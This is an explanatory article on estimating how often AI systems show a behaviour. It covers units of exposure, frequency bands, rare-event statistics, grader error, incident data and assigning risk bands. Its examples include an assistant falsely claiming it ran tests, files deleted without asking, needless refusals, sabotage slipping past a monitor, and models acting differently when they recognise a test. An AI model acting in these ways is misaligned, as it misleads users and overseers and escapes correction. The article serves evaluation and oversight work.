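# Estimating how often an AI system behaves a given way when the true rate is unknown: low, medium and high frequency bands and their limits

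## What a behaviour rate is, and what low, medium and high can mean

An AI system's behaviour rate is the number of times the system shows a defined behaviour divided by the number of occasions on which it could have. Developers, auditors and regulators want to know this rate for deception, needless refusals, errors and actions that go beyond what a user asked for, because a fault that occurs once in ten uses needs a different response from one that occurs once in ten million. Often nobody can measure the rate, so assessors may use a frequency band instead, which is a category such as low, medium or high that stands for a range of rates, whether or not anyone has stated the range's limits.

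Suppose a company runs a coding assistant that sometimes tells a user it has run the tests when it has not. To count these false claims, someone first has to decide what qualifies, such as whether to include cases where the assistant ran only half the tests, or ran them all but before its last edit. Then a grader, which may be a person or another model, compares each claim in the logs with the commands the assistant executed and labels it true or false. Assume the grader makes no mistakes. In one week the assistant sends 200,000 messages in 10,000 conversations with 1,000 users, and 400 of those messages contain a false claim. Those 400 messages were in 300 conversations with 200 users.

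The assistant gives a wrong test report in 400 of 200,000 messages (0.2%), in 300 of 10,000 conversations (3%), and to 200 of 1,000 users in a week (20%). All three rates are correct and come from the same logs, but the largest is a hundred times the smallest because each uses a different unit of exposure, meaning whatever the analyst counts in the denominator. The analyst could also count only the messages that report on tests. If there are 8,000 of these, the assistant gets 5% of them wrong, which is probably the figure a programmer reading such a report would want.

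No fixed factor converts one of these rates into another. Each user receives 200 messages a week on average, so if the false claims were spread randomly across messages, about 33% of users would receive at least one (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). Only 20% do, because the cases cluster among people whose projects provoke the behaviour repeatedly. An analyst cannot work out the share of users affected from the per-message rate without knowing about this clustering.

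The base rate is the true behaviour rate over all real use of the deployed system in a stated period, such as the calendar year. The week of logs in the example covers only part of that use, but it is decent evidence about the base rate unless users' habits shift or the company updates the model during the period.

### What a band can be

Suppose the company publishes a safety report with the line "false test claims: medium". A reader could take "medium" in several ways. It may be a bare word, which conveys the writer's impression without committing to a number. It may be an anchored band, a word whose numerical limits the company has stated somewhere, such as "medium: 1% to 10% of conversations". Or it may be a rank, meaning only that the behaviour falls somewhere in the middle of the twenty the company tracks.

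A rank doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs. If the company fixes several of the other faults, false test claims can move from medium to high even if the assistant makes them just as often. An anchored band avoids this problem, but only if its limits have a stated unit of exposure. Without one, the limits just given put the assistant below medium when counting messages, in medium when counting conversations and above medium when counting users.

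The label "medium" is also ambiguous about what the writer was unsure of. It could mean that the writer counted carefully and found a rate of about 5%, or that the writer had no idea of the rate and chose the middle. Even when exactly 5% of test reports are known to be false, nobody can tell from the rate whether the next one will be. The rate itself can also be uncertain. A grader who finds one false report in 20 arrives at 5%, and so does a grader who finds 500 in 10,000, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.1% to 25% in the first case and from about 4.6% to 5.4% in the second. The difference hardly matters to a user deciding whether to trust one report. It matters to the company, which has 8,000 such reports a week, because the small sample is compatible with anything from about ten false ones to about 2,000.

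### Kent's attempt to fix the words

American intelligence analysts ran into these problems in the early 1950s. In March 1951 they issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who served on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the chairman and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, who had all agreed to the wording, and found that they also disagreed about its meaning, with odds ranging from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

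Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give words for likelihood fixed numerical meanings. Their first chart started from 11 phrases and attached odds to each. They dropped it because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers could not have inferred them from the words. The second chart started from the numbers and had five steps: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take about 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take about 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take about 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). The steps left a gap between 12% and 20%, and Kent explained "unlikely", a synonym for "probably not", as a chance of about one in four rather than 30%. Still, a reader who had the chart would not have mistaken 65% for 20%.

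Kent also wanted a way to mark ignorance, so he reserved the word "possible", with no adjective before it, for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. He separated things that are knowable but unknown to the analyst, such as whether an airfield is military, from things no one can know yet, such as whether an undecided government will lengthen the runway. For use that has already happened, a behaviour rate is the first kind of unknown, because it has a value that the analyst has not found out.

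Some colleagues laughed at the scheme. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought he was forcing a bogus precision on ordinary language. He dropped the idea of printing the chart in the back of every estimate. According to the CIA's introduction to Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify "did not prevail".

### Published scales and their limits

Other institutions later published limits. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the likelihood terms for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The European Commission's guideline on the official product information for medicines prescribes the words companies use for side effects. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, contains a scale for mishaps in military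 equipment. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) scores national emergencies from 1 to 5.

| Scale | Published in or by | What the limits measure | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC likelihood | Mastrandrea and colleagues | Probability of an event or outcome | Virtually certain 99–100%; very likely 90–100%; likely 66–100%; about as likely as not 33–66%; unlikely 0–33%; very unlikely 0–10%; exceptionally unlikely 0–1% |
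| EU side effects | European Commission | Share of patients who have the reaction over a representative period of treatment | Very common 10% or more; common 1% to under 10%; uncommon 0.1% to under 1%; rare 0.01% to under 0.1%; very rare under 0.01%; not known |
| US military mishaps | *MIL-STD-882E* | Mishaps in the life of one item, or across a fleet | Frequent, probable, occasional, remote: defined in words, with example numbers in an appendix; improbable: generally under one in a million; eliminated: cannot occur |
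| UK national risks | UK government | Chance of at least one occurrence in five years (two years for malicious acts) | 5: over 25%; 4: 5–25%; 3: 1–5%; 2: 0.2–1%; 1: under 0.2% |

The scales differ in whether their bands overlap and in how wide the bands are. The IPCC's terms overlap, so something with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". The EU's categories do not overlap, and the middle ones (common, uncommon, rare) are decade bands, which are anchored bands whose upper limit is ten times the lower. The likelihood bands in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) are narrower, with each covering values five times greater than the band below it. They form one side of a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood band with a band for severity (how bad the result is if the thing happens).

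These words mean different things on different scales. An 8% chance is "very unlikely" in an IPCC report and "almost certainly not" on Kent's chart, but a side effect that strikes 8% of patients is "common". The scales differ more at the low end, where "exceptionally unlikely" reaches up to 1%, "very rare" stops at 0.01%, and "improbable" in the American military standard stops at 0.0001%. Each of those limits is a hundredth of the one before, though in ordinary speech the three terms sound about equally reassuring. The scales differ partly because one may measure the chance that a scientific finding is wrong and another the share of patients who suffer a liver injury, but that does not help a reader who sees the word without its scale.

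The words low, medium and high also mean different things on different scales. The University of Massachusetts' *FY 26 Likelihood Rating Scale* defines "high" as a probability above 75%, "medium" as 50% to 75%, "low" as 25% to 50% and "negligible" as anything up to 25%. The UK government's 2026 guide gives a future pandemic a likelihood of 5–25% and labels that "High", though the whole range would be "negligible" on the Massachusetts scale.

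The label is not stable even within Whitehall. The UK government's 2025 register labels the same 5–25% band "Highly unlikely", a term it takes from the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use. Coverage of the 2026 edition has split in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine, in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, described a cyber attack on water infrastructure, scored at 5–25%, as "highly unlikely", while the Business Continuity Institute, in BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), said that a catastrophic pandemic had a high likelihood. Both labels are defensible, because "highly unlikely" describes the chance itself and "high" gives its rank, one step from the top in a list of emergencies that are all fairly improbable. The government gives that improbability as its reason for starting the top band at only 25%. A reader who sees only the word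 cannot tell which meaning was intended, and psychologists have tested whether printing the numbers beside it helps.

The drug and military scales are the most explicit about the unit of exposure. The European Commission wants companies to convert rates per unit of time into the share of patients affected over a representative period, such as a week, three months or a year. *MIL-STD-882E* describes every level twice, once for a single item and once for the fleet. A "remote" mishap is unlikely in the life of any one item but can reasonably be expected to happen somewhere in the fleet. With the coding assistant, a behaviour can likewise be unlikely in any one message but reasonably expected across all of them.

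Sources differ more in how they treat uncertainty about the rate. Mastrandrea and colleagues give it a separate scale, on which authors state their confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far it agrees. They tell authors not to interpret confidence as a probability, and not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. For the previous assessment, the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* had defined confidence as odds, with "high confidence" at about 8 chances in 10. The article *Confident, likely, or both* notes criticism that the distinctions between the IPCC's scales remain unclear. The labels probably add to the confusion, because the IPCC uses "low", "medium" and "high" for confidence, while nearly everywhere else they describe likelihood. The British register also rates confidence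 separately, and shows it as lines extending from each plotted risk.

The European Commission gives the fullest instructions for handling thin evidence. Where sources disagree, a company normally picks the category for the highest frequency. It may not derive a frequency from spontaneous reports, which are the equivalent of user complaints about an AI system. If nobody in the relevant studies had the reaction, the company takes 3 divided by the number of people studied as the upper limit. (At that rate, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases.) With 3,600 people and no cases, the limit is 1 in 1,200, so the label must read "rare" even though "very rare" would fit the observations just as well. The company may write "not known" only in exceptional cases. By the same arithmetic, a grader who reads 3,600 randomly chosen messages from the coding assistant and finds no false claims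 still hasn't ruled out a rate of about 167 false claims a week.

People who assess AI systems disagree about what to do when the available logs are less complete than the ones in this example. Some would report a coarse band because the evidence doesn't support anything more precise. Others would try to estimate the rate itself, by measuring it on realistic use before release or by forecasting it from tests. Others would ask people with relevant knowledge for a numerical probability and publish it, however rough. And some would stop looking for a frequency and decide on other grounds, such as how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it.

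## Why the true rate of a behaviour is often out of reach

In the coding assistant example, the logs were complete, the grader made no mistakes and the fault occurred 400 times a week. People who assess real AI systems rarely have all three advantages. They could get some of what they lack with more money and some with access to the developer's records, but nobody, including the developer, can get the rest.

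### Rare behaviours need very large samples

If the true rate of a behaviour is p, the chance that it never appears in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who never sees the behaviour can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate the tester can't reject is therefore the one where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so this highest rate is p ≈ 3/n.

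This is the rule of three, which the European Commission applies to side effects that nobody in a study had. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records match a description, uses 90% confidence, where the constant is 2.3 instead of 3; at 99% confidence, the constant is 4.6.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to bound a rate below 1%. Bounding it below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million clean trials, or about 47 million trials if one of them fails. A rate that low can still matter, because a service that handles a billion messages a day would produce the behaviour about a hundred times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events testers will almost never see still happen in current public deployments. *Estimating Rare Events in Language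 Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result, meaning no harmful outputs, favours the safer of two versions of a model. If one version gives harmful output on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, the safer version is about 14 times as likely to get a clean result on the 520 harmful requests in a test set called AdvBench. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a clean result barely helps tell the two apart. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't shift the odds by a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000 and the other is half that.

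Kaur uses 100,000 as the feasible maximum, which looks low for ordinary chat. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest's automated system labels over a million items a day. At that pace, 30 million would take a month. To get more from its labelling budget, Pinterest also samples risky-looking posts more often, which raised the share of violations in its samples by a factor of 6 to 11, and then corrects for this when estimating the overall rate. This method requires a score that already partly predicts the behaviour.

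The number of trials a developer can run depends more on the price of each trial than on any fixed limit. If a test conversation costs one cent to generate and grade, 30 million of them cost $300,000, which a large developer could pay. If each trial is a long agent task costing $10, 30 million trials cost $300 million.

The trials also have to be independent, and a bigger budget doesn't guarantee that. Thirty million rewordings of the same 500 requests are closer to 500 trials than to 30 million. A tester who wants a base rate also can't use fewer trials by searching for the behaviour with prompts chosen to provoke it. One reproduced case shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, but as Kaur points out, the success rate of such a search depends on how the tester provokes and scores the output as well as on the model.

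Engineers who certify aircraft software have met the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. A system at that limit runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so a test of one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to reach the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but these systems were so expensive that testers could rarely use more than ten. Testers would need at least one failure to estimate the rate, and an estimate based on only one would be very imprecise.

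Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. The first was to extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as programmers removed bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

A second approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. When failures are rare, testing can't easily show that the assumption of independence is wrong. In an example from Butler and Finelli, an engineer who assumes independence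 puts the rate of joint failures at about one in 10 billion per hour when it is really one in 10 million. Even at the higher rate, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

Someone assessing an AI model may be tempted to do the same. If the model attempts sabotage in 1 in 10,000 tasks and a monitor misses 1 in 1,000 attempts, the assessor might multiply the two and report a rate of undetected sabotage of 1 in 10 million, without running anything like 30 million trials. The product is right only if the monitor catches attempts in real use as reliably as it caught those in the test.

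Ashmore (2014) replied in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify the reliability of some software, and should when they can. About 4.61 million successful tests support a claim of one failure in a million at 99% confidence, and running that many is easy for small programs. Ashmore's test rig ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million, and a modest 32-core machine could try them all within a day, leaving no rate to estimate. Ashmore also argued that an estimate within a factor of ten, roughly the precision of a decade band, would be enough for useful decisions about a whole system.

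Ashmore conceded that the approach fails for software that runs continuously, where 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours of running time. He also conceded that it needs an automatic way to check answers and a realistic mix of inputs. Butler and Finelli had already allowed an exception for systems that run slowly in service but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years.

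A chatbot is easier to test than a flight computer in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But it is much harder to test than Ashmore's small program, because nobody can try every input. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word strings, and real prompts are usually longer.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that after a system has run for some number of hours without failing, an engineer with no other evidence can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run as long again without failing. Littlewood also distinguishes the reliability a system achieves from the reliability anyone can demonstrate beforehand. Some airliners have had superb safety records that nobody could have demonstrated by testing before they flew. Similarly, a developer may not learn that a behaviour occurs once in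 10 million conversations until the public has had a few hundred million of them.

Spending more therefore makes testing useful for rarer behaviours, and for much rarer ones when each conversation is cheap to run. When tasks are expensive, or a behaviour would be unacceptable even at one in a billion, no realistic budget is large enough, and people have to justify their decisions in other ways.

### Graders make mistakes

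Thirty million transcripts are too many for people to read, so a model has to grade them. If the model wrongly flags one harmless transcript in a thousand, it will produce about 30,000 false alarms. At a true rate of 1 in 10 million, the full set would contain about three real cases.

If the grader's error rates are available, an analyst can correct for them. Call the true rate θ, the grader's recall r (the share of true cases it flags) and its false positive rate f (the share of harmless cases it flags). The measured rate m consists of the true cases that the grader catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

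m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it for models that grade other models.

If the true rate is 0.1%, a million messages include 1,000 that show the behaviour. A grader with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 900 of these and 999 of the other 999,000. More than half of its 1,899 flags are wrong, and the measured rate is about 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. The correction gives the true rate: (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001.

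Dobi and colleagues work through this same case and stress that, for rare behaviours, false positives cause most of the error. Even if recall fell to 50%, the measured rate would still be about 0.15%, or 1.5 times the true rate.

The correction gives the true rate in this example because f is known exactly. A team that believed f was 0.15% would get a corrected rate of 0.04%, and one that believed it was 0.2% would get a negative rate. To estimate f to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 380,000 harmless messages.

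It takes less work to have people review only the messages the grader flags, which in the example means 1,899 messages instead of a million. If the reviewers are reliable, this removes the false positives, but it doesn't find the cases the grader missed. To estimate the grader's recall, people have to find true cases without its help, and a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about ten.

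Chen and colleagues favour methods that use human labels more efficiently. One of these, prediction-powered inference, takes the grader's rate on a large sample and subtracts the grader's average error on a smaller sample that people have also labelled. In their analysis, it gives tighter estimates than the older correction. It still depends on the human-labelled sample, which may contain no true cases if the behaviour is rare.

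The grader's errors can also change with the model it grades. The denominator of the correction, r − f, measures how well a grader tells true cases from harmless ones, and when it is small, the corrected rate becomes very unstable. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two other models' answers to biology questions. The equivalent of r − f was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, where 1 is a perfect grader and 0 a useless one. A developer who measures a grader's error rates on last year's model and reuses them on this year's could get a worse estimate than with no correction. In Fiedler's test, sharing error rates between the two models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

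The correction can also fail completely. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated pass/fail gate flagged nothing, but human review confirmed 23 defects. When m is zero, the formula's numerator is zero or negative, so no choice of error rates can recover the missed defects.

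When a grader flags nothing, we can still put an upper limit on the rate if we know the grader's recall. The rule of three becomes 3/(n × r), where n is the number of conversations and r is the recall. For those 100 conversations, a recall of 20% would give a limit of 15%. But this gate caught none of the 23 known defects, so its recall may be zero, in which case finding no flags is compatible with any rate.

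The reported rate was zero because the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a hard-coded check, and nobody had connected the gate to the model that graded quality. In a set of 220 conversations, that model wrote a note about a suspected bug 125 times, and none of the notes reached the gate. The model also had no suitable category for these problems, and filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The conversations were simulated, came from one client and leaned towards difficult scenarios, so the study is poor evidence of how often ordering agents fail. It is better evidence that a reported rate of zero can come from a missing connection within the evaluation, which is easy to fix once somebody reads the transcripts.

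Human readers miss things too. When two people independently labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found 15 with defects and the other found 9, with 8 in common. Adding readers narrows this gap when the extra cases are oversights, but it doesn't settle cases where careful readers disagree about what counts as a defect.

### What OpenAI could count

OpenAI's published figures show what a developer can estimate when it has logs, a budget and graders. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often users showed signs of serious distress or dependence.

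| Signs in the conversation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The per-user figures are three to seven times the per-message figures, so the rate again depends on the unit of exposure. The definitions in the suicide row also differ, since the user figure counts only explicit indicators while the message figure also counts implicit ones.

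These shares are small, but 0.15% of every 100 million weekly users is 150,000 people. OpenAI called the figures its best current estimates and warned that they might change substantially as its definitions and methods improved. Its explanation is again grader error, because its system has to tolerate false positives to catch a useful share of the true cases. OpenAI compared this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the 0.01% figure for messages is the raw share flagged, a false positive rate of one in 20,000 would account for half of it.

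These rates measure what users do. For how often ChatGPT responds badly, OpenAI published only relative changes. It estimated that an update had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about mental health, by 65% in those about self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% of sensitive conversations, or from 0.2% to 0.07%, and readers can't tell which.

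OpenAI gave absolute scores for tests made of difficult conversations. On the mental-health test, the updated model met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for its predecessor. But OpenAI had picked the test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad answers, and it said the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Nobody can convert the updated model's 8% failure rate on the test into a base rate for real use without knowing how much harder the test is.

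A true rate can also be out of reach, whatever the resources available, because experts disagree about which responses count as bad. OpenAI asked psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors to judge whether responses were desirable, and they agreed 71–77% of the time. If clinicians disagree on about a quarter of the cases, the number of bad responses depends on whose judgement is used. OpenAI could get a precise rate by choosing one rule and applying it consistently, but other clinicians could reasonably reject that rule.

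### Private logs and missing denominators

Outsiders can't attempt OpenAI's calculation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect detailed records about their own systems, but that outsiders can't analyse records that stay inside the company. Developers often have reasons to keep these records internal, including users' privacy. Dobi and colleagues published Pinterest's method in enough detail for others to test it, but they kept the absolute rates confidential and reported relative changes.

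The public does have incident reports. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on media coverage, held 1,200 incidents by October 2025. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, such collections lack the activity logs and system details that would show what a model did. They also contain no count of the occasions when nothing went wrong, which is a more basic flaw for estimating a rate.

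Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name three things that a raw count of incident reports mixes together: how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, how much people use the system, and how likely anyone is to notice and report an incident. If reports double in a year, any one of these may have doubled. Comparing systems is hard for the same reason. Suppose one assistant appears in 40 reports and another in 10. If the first has a hundred times as many users, its incident rate per user is probably lower, unless journalists also watch it less closely.

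Reporting is uneven as well as incomplete. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares incident records with companies' disclosures to American investors, and finds that the databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, but this may reflect OpenAI's fame and number of users as much as its models' conduct. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own collection, where the largest block of entries comes from a single independent research site. Vendors that disclose their failures thoroughly look worse in such a list, and safeguards that work seldom appear in it.

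California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report collisions, and the state also has records of the miles driven autonomously, which provide the denominator for a collision rate. Abraham and colleagues could therefore use distance as the unit of exposure and compare the official record with incidents reported in the media. They concluded that statistical models run on incident databases are inadequate for judging risk without expert interpretation.

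For fraud that uses deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), they had no measure comparable to miles. Instead, they used the number of stars that users of the code-hosting site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools, discounted for age. This is an imaginative stand-in, but starring a tool doesn't mean using it, let alone attempting fraud with it.

A law like California's could supply the missing denominators for chatbots and agents, since developers already count messages and users. The denominator for a particular behaviour takes more work. To count the occasions on which a model could have deceived someone, a grader has to judge which conversations offered the opportunity, as well as which contained deception, and the extra judgements add their own errors. No such law would cover models that anyone can download and run on a private machine, because nobody holds the full record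 of their use. Neither money nor a legal right to see the developer's logs would create that record.

### Rates change, and new conditions can change behaviour

Even a perfect count covers only past behaviour. Littlewood points out that a program's reliability means its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. Engineers could not predict reliability in one environment from tests in another.

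An AI system's environment is largely what people type into it, which changes with the news, the school year and the tricks circulating on social media. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, daily changes in their measured rates came less from sampling error than from shifts in the mix of topics and difficult labelling decisions, neither of which a larger sample would fix.

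Developers also change the system itself. OpenAI's estimated 65% improvement was relative to a version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025, about ten weeks before it published the figure. A rate measured carefully in August would have been nearly three times too high by late October. Littlewood advises treating critical software as new after every fix, and counting only the failure-free running since then, because the fix may have introduced a fault. Applied strictly, this advice would make a developer who needs 30 million clean trials start again after every update.

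An assessor with enough money and access can keep measuring and stay reasonably up to date. Predicting behaviour in conditions that haven't occurred yet is harder. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a mathematical result on how far an observer with complete data on an AI's behaviour can predict what it will do when conditions change. The paper assumes that the AI is competent, has learned correctly what its actions lead to in the environment where people observe it, and picks the action it expects to work best.

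In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Two in five patients have healthy blood pressure. An observer knows exactly how often each treatment works in patients with and without healthy blood pressure. The hospital then gives every patient a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy, and the observer has to predict which treatment the AI will choose.

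The records show that A works for one of the two patients whose blood pressure was healthy anyway, and that B works for both. They don't show how either treatment does at healthy blood pressure for the other three patients, who never had it. The AI's choice therefore depends on what it expects for those three. If it expects B to work for two of them and A for none, B wins overall by four patients to one. If it expects A to work for all three and B for none, A wins by four to two. Both sets of expectations fit every observation, so the observer can't tell which one the AI holds or which treatment it will pick.

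Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in advance. Their condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old data. When it is not met, at least one set of expectations fits the observations and leads the AI to make that choice. More observations of the same kind would not help, since the example already assumes unlimited data.

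The theorem concerns idealised agents, and language models are messier. It also deals with what is possible, and two explanations that fit the data equally well may not be equally plausible. An assessor who knew how developers had trained the AI, or could examine its internal workings, might have good reason to prefer one, but behavioural records alone don't provide that reason, however complete. A test is also a new condition, and a model that recognises it as a test may behave differently than in ordinary use.

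### Asking the model

Asking the model how it usually behaves would take much less work. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, tried this with everyday habits, such as whether an agent asks the user questions before starting, when it searches the web and what it does if the user's requirements conflict. They defined 23 habits, each with a few possible forms, and had 18 models carry out 86 tasks three times each with a simulated user. A separate model then labelled the 4,644 records.

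Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice questionnaire about their typical behaviour. The researchers asked every question ten times and shuffled the options each time. On average, the answer a model gave most often matched what it did most often for 50.9% of the habits, while picking at random would have matched 33.3%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, described 16 of its 23 habits correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 described 8 correctly, which is barely better than chance.

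The models have stable habits, so a lack of them doesn't explain the mismatch. When Song and colleagues profiled a model on a tenth of the tasks and looked for the closest match among profiles built from the remaining tasks, they found the same model 80% of the time. Labelling errors may explain part of the mismatch, since the model that labelled the records agreed with the majority of human annotators in about 84% of cases. This error is probably too small to explain a mismatch on half the habits.

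The questionnaire was also an easy version of the problem, because models only had to report the most common form of a habit that shows up in ordinary work. Most of the habits are harmless, so a model had little to gain by misreporting them. An assessor who wants to know whether a model deceives users once in a thousand conversations or once in a million needs a much more precise answer, on a subject where a deceptive model's answers are least reliable. Spending more on questionnaires wouldn't fix this. Developers might eventually train models to describe themselves more accurately, but they would have to compare the answers with observed rates to find out whether the training had worked.

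## The case for coarse frequency bands

An assessor who can't measure a rate can often still tell whether it is nearer to one in ten or one in a million. People who favour frequency bands think this is worth reporting, and that giving a band is more honest than giving a figure such as 0.37% that nobody could defend.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue for coarse bands in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely accidents are and how bad they would be. Engineers can work out how often a power system will fail from the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. A neural network doesn't divide into parts like these, and nobody has failure records for kinds of harm that haven't happened yet. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to estimate only the order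 of magnitude. The width of the band also replaces the separate error estimate they would otherwise have to work out for every number.

Choosing a coarse band takes less work than fitting an interval to the evidence, and a developer may have hundreds of behaviours to consider. A fitted interval would represent the uncertainty just as honestly and would often be narrower, but Wisakanto and colleagues would rather cover many risks roughly than a few precisely. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. A team that spends its whole budget on measuring needless refusals may never find out that its assistant deletes people's files. However, the time saved is mostly in choosing the band, and Wisakanto and colleagues admit that documenting the reasons for each choice takes a lot of expertise and time, possibly too much for an urgent decision.

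Bands also let more people contribute estimates. A support worker who has read 500 complaints may have a good idea of how common a fault is without being able to produce a confidence interval. To help such people, Wisakanto and colleagues match each band with familiar events, such as being struck by lightning in a given year.

Finally, if the company would do the same thing at every rate in the band, it doesn't need to know the exact rate, even when someone could measure it.

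### Assigning a band

Suppose the company with the coding assistant is about to release a new version that customers will run on their own servers, where the company can't see the logs. It is worried about lost files.

The assessors first define the behavior as the assistant deleting or overwriting a file without asking, when the task didn't require it to change that file. They decide to estimate the behavior's frequency per completed task over the first three months after release.

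In 1,500 test tasks, the assistant did this six times, a rate of 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15% to 0.87%. Customers using the previous version sent in 40 complaints about lost files, which show that the behaviour happens in real use, but not how often. The assessors also ask three engineers for the likely rate. Two expect more deletions in customers' projects, which are messier than the test projects, and estimate up to 0.8%. The third thinks the test tasks were unusually hard and guesses 0.2%.

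The company should base the limits of the bands on the decisions it has to make. In the low band, below 0.1%, it would release the assistant unchanged. In the medium band, from 0.1% to 1%, it would add a prompt asking the user to confirm each deletion. In the high band, above 1%, it would delay the release. It should fix the limits before anyone sees the test results, because otherwise someone who wants to release on time may find a reason to move one.

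All the estimates here fall between 0.1% and 1%, so the assessors place the behaviour in the medium band. If the estimates had fallen on both sides of a limit, the assessors would have needed a rule for choosing a band. The European Commission's rule for side effects is normally to take the higher frequency. In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, team members estimate separately, compare their reasoning where the estimates differ widely, and then use the highest estimate that remains. This is cautious, but larger teams will tend to produce higher results, so the result is not the team's best guess.

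The assessors then record how they reached the band. Wisakanto and colleagues ask for the main assumptions, the quality of the evidence, known uncertainties and biases, and how much the answer would change if an assumption were wrong. The most important assumption here is that customers' projects resemble the test projects. If the assistant deleted files three times as often in real projects, the rate would be 1.2% and the band would be high. The assessors have little evidence on this, so they record their confidence separately, as low.

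Finally, they set a date for review and make someone responsible for it. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend reassessing after a major model update or when someone discovers a new exploit. The company might review the estimate after three months, or sooner if complaints double.

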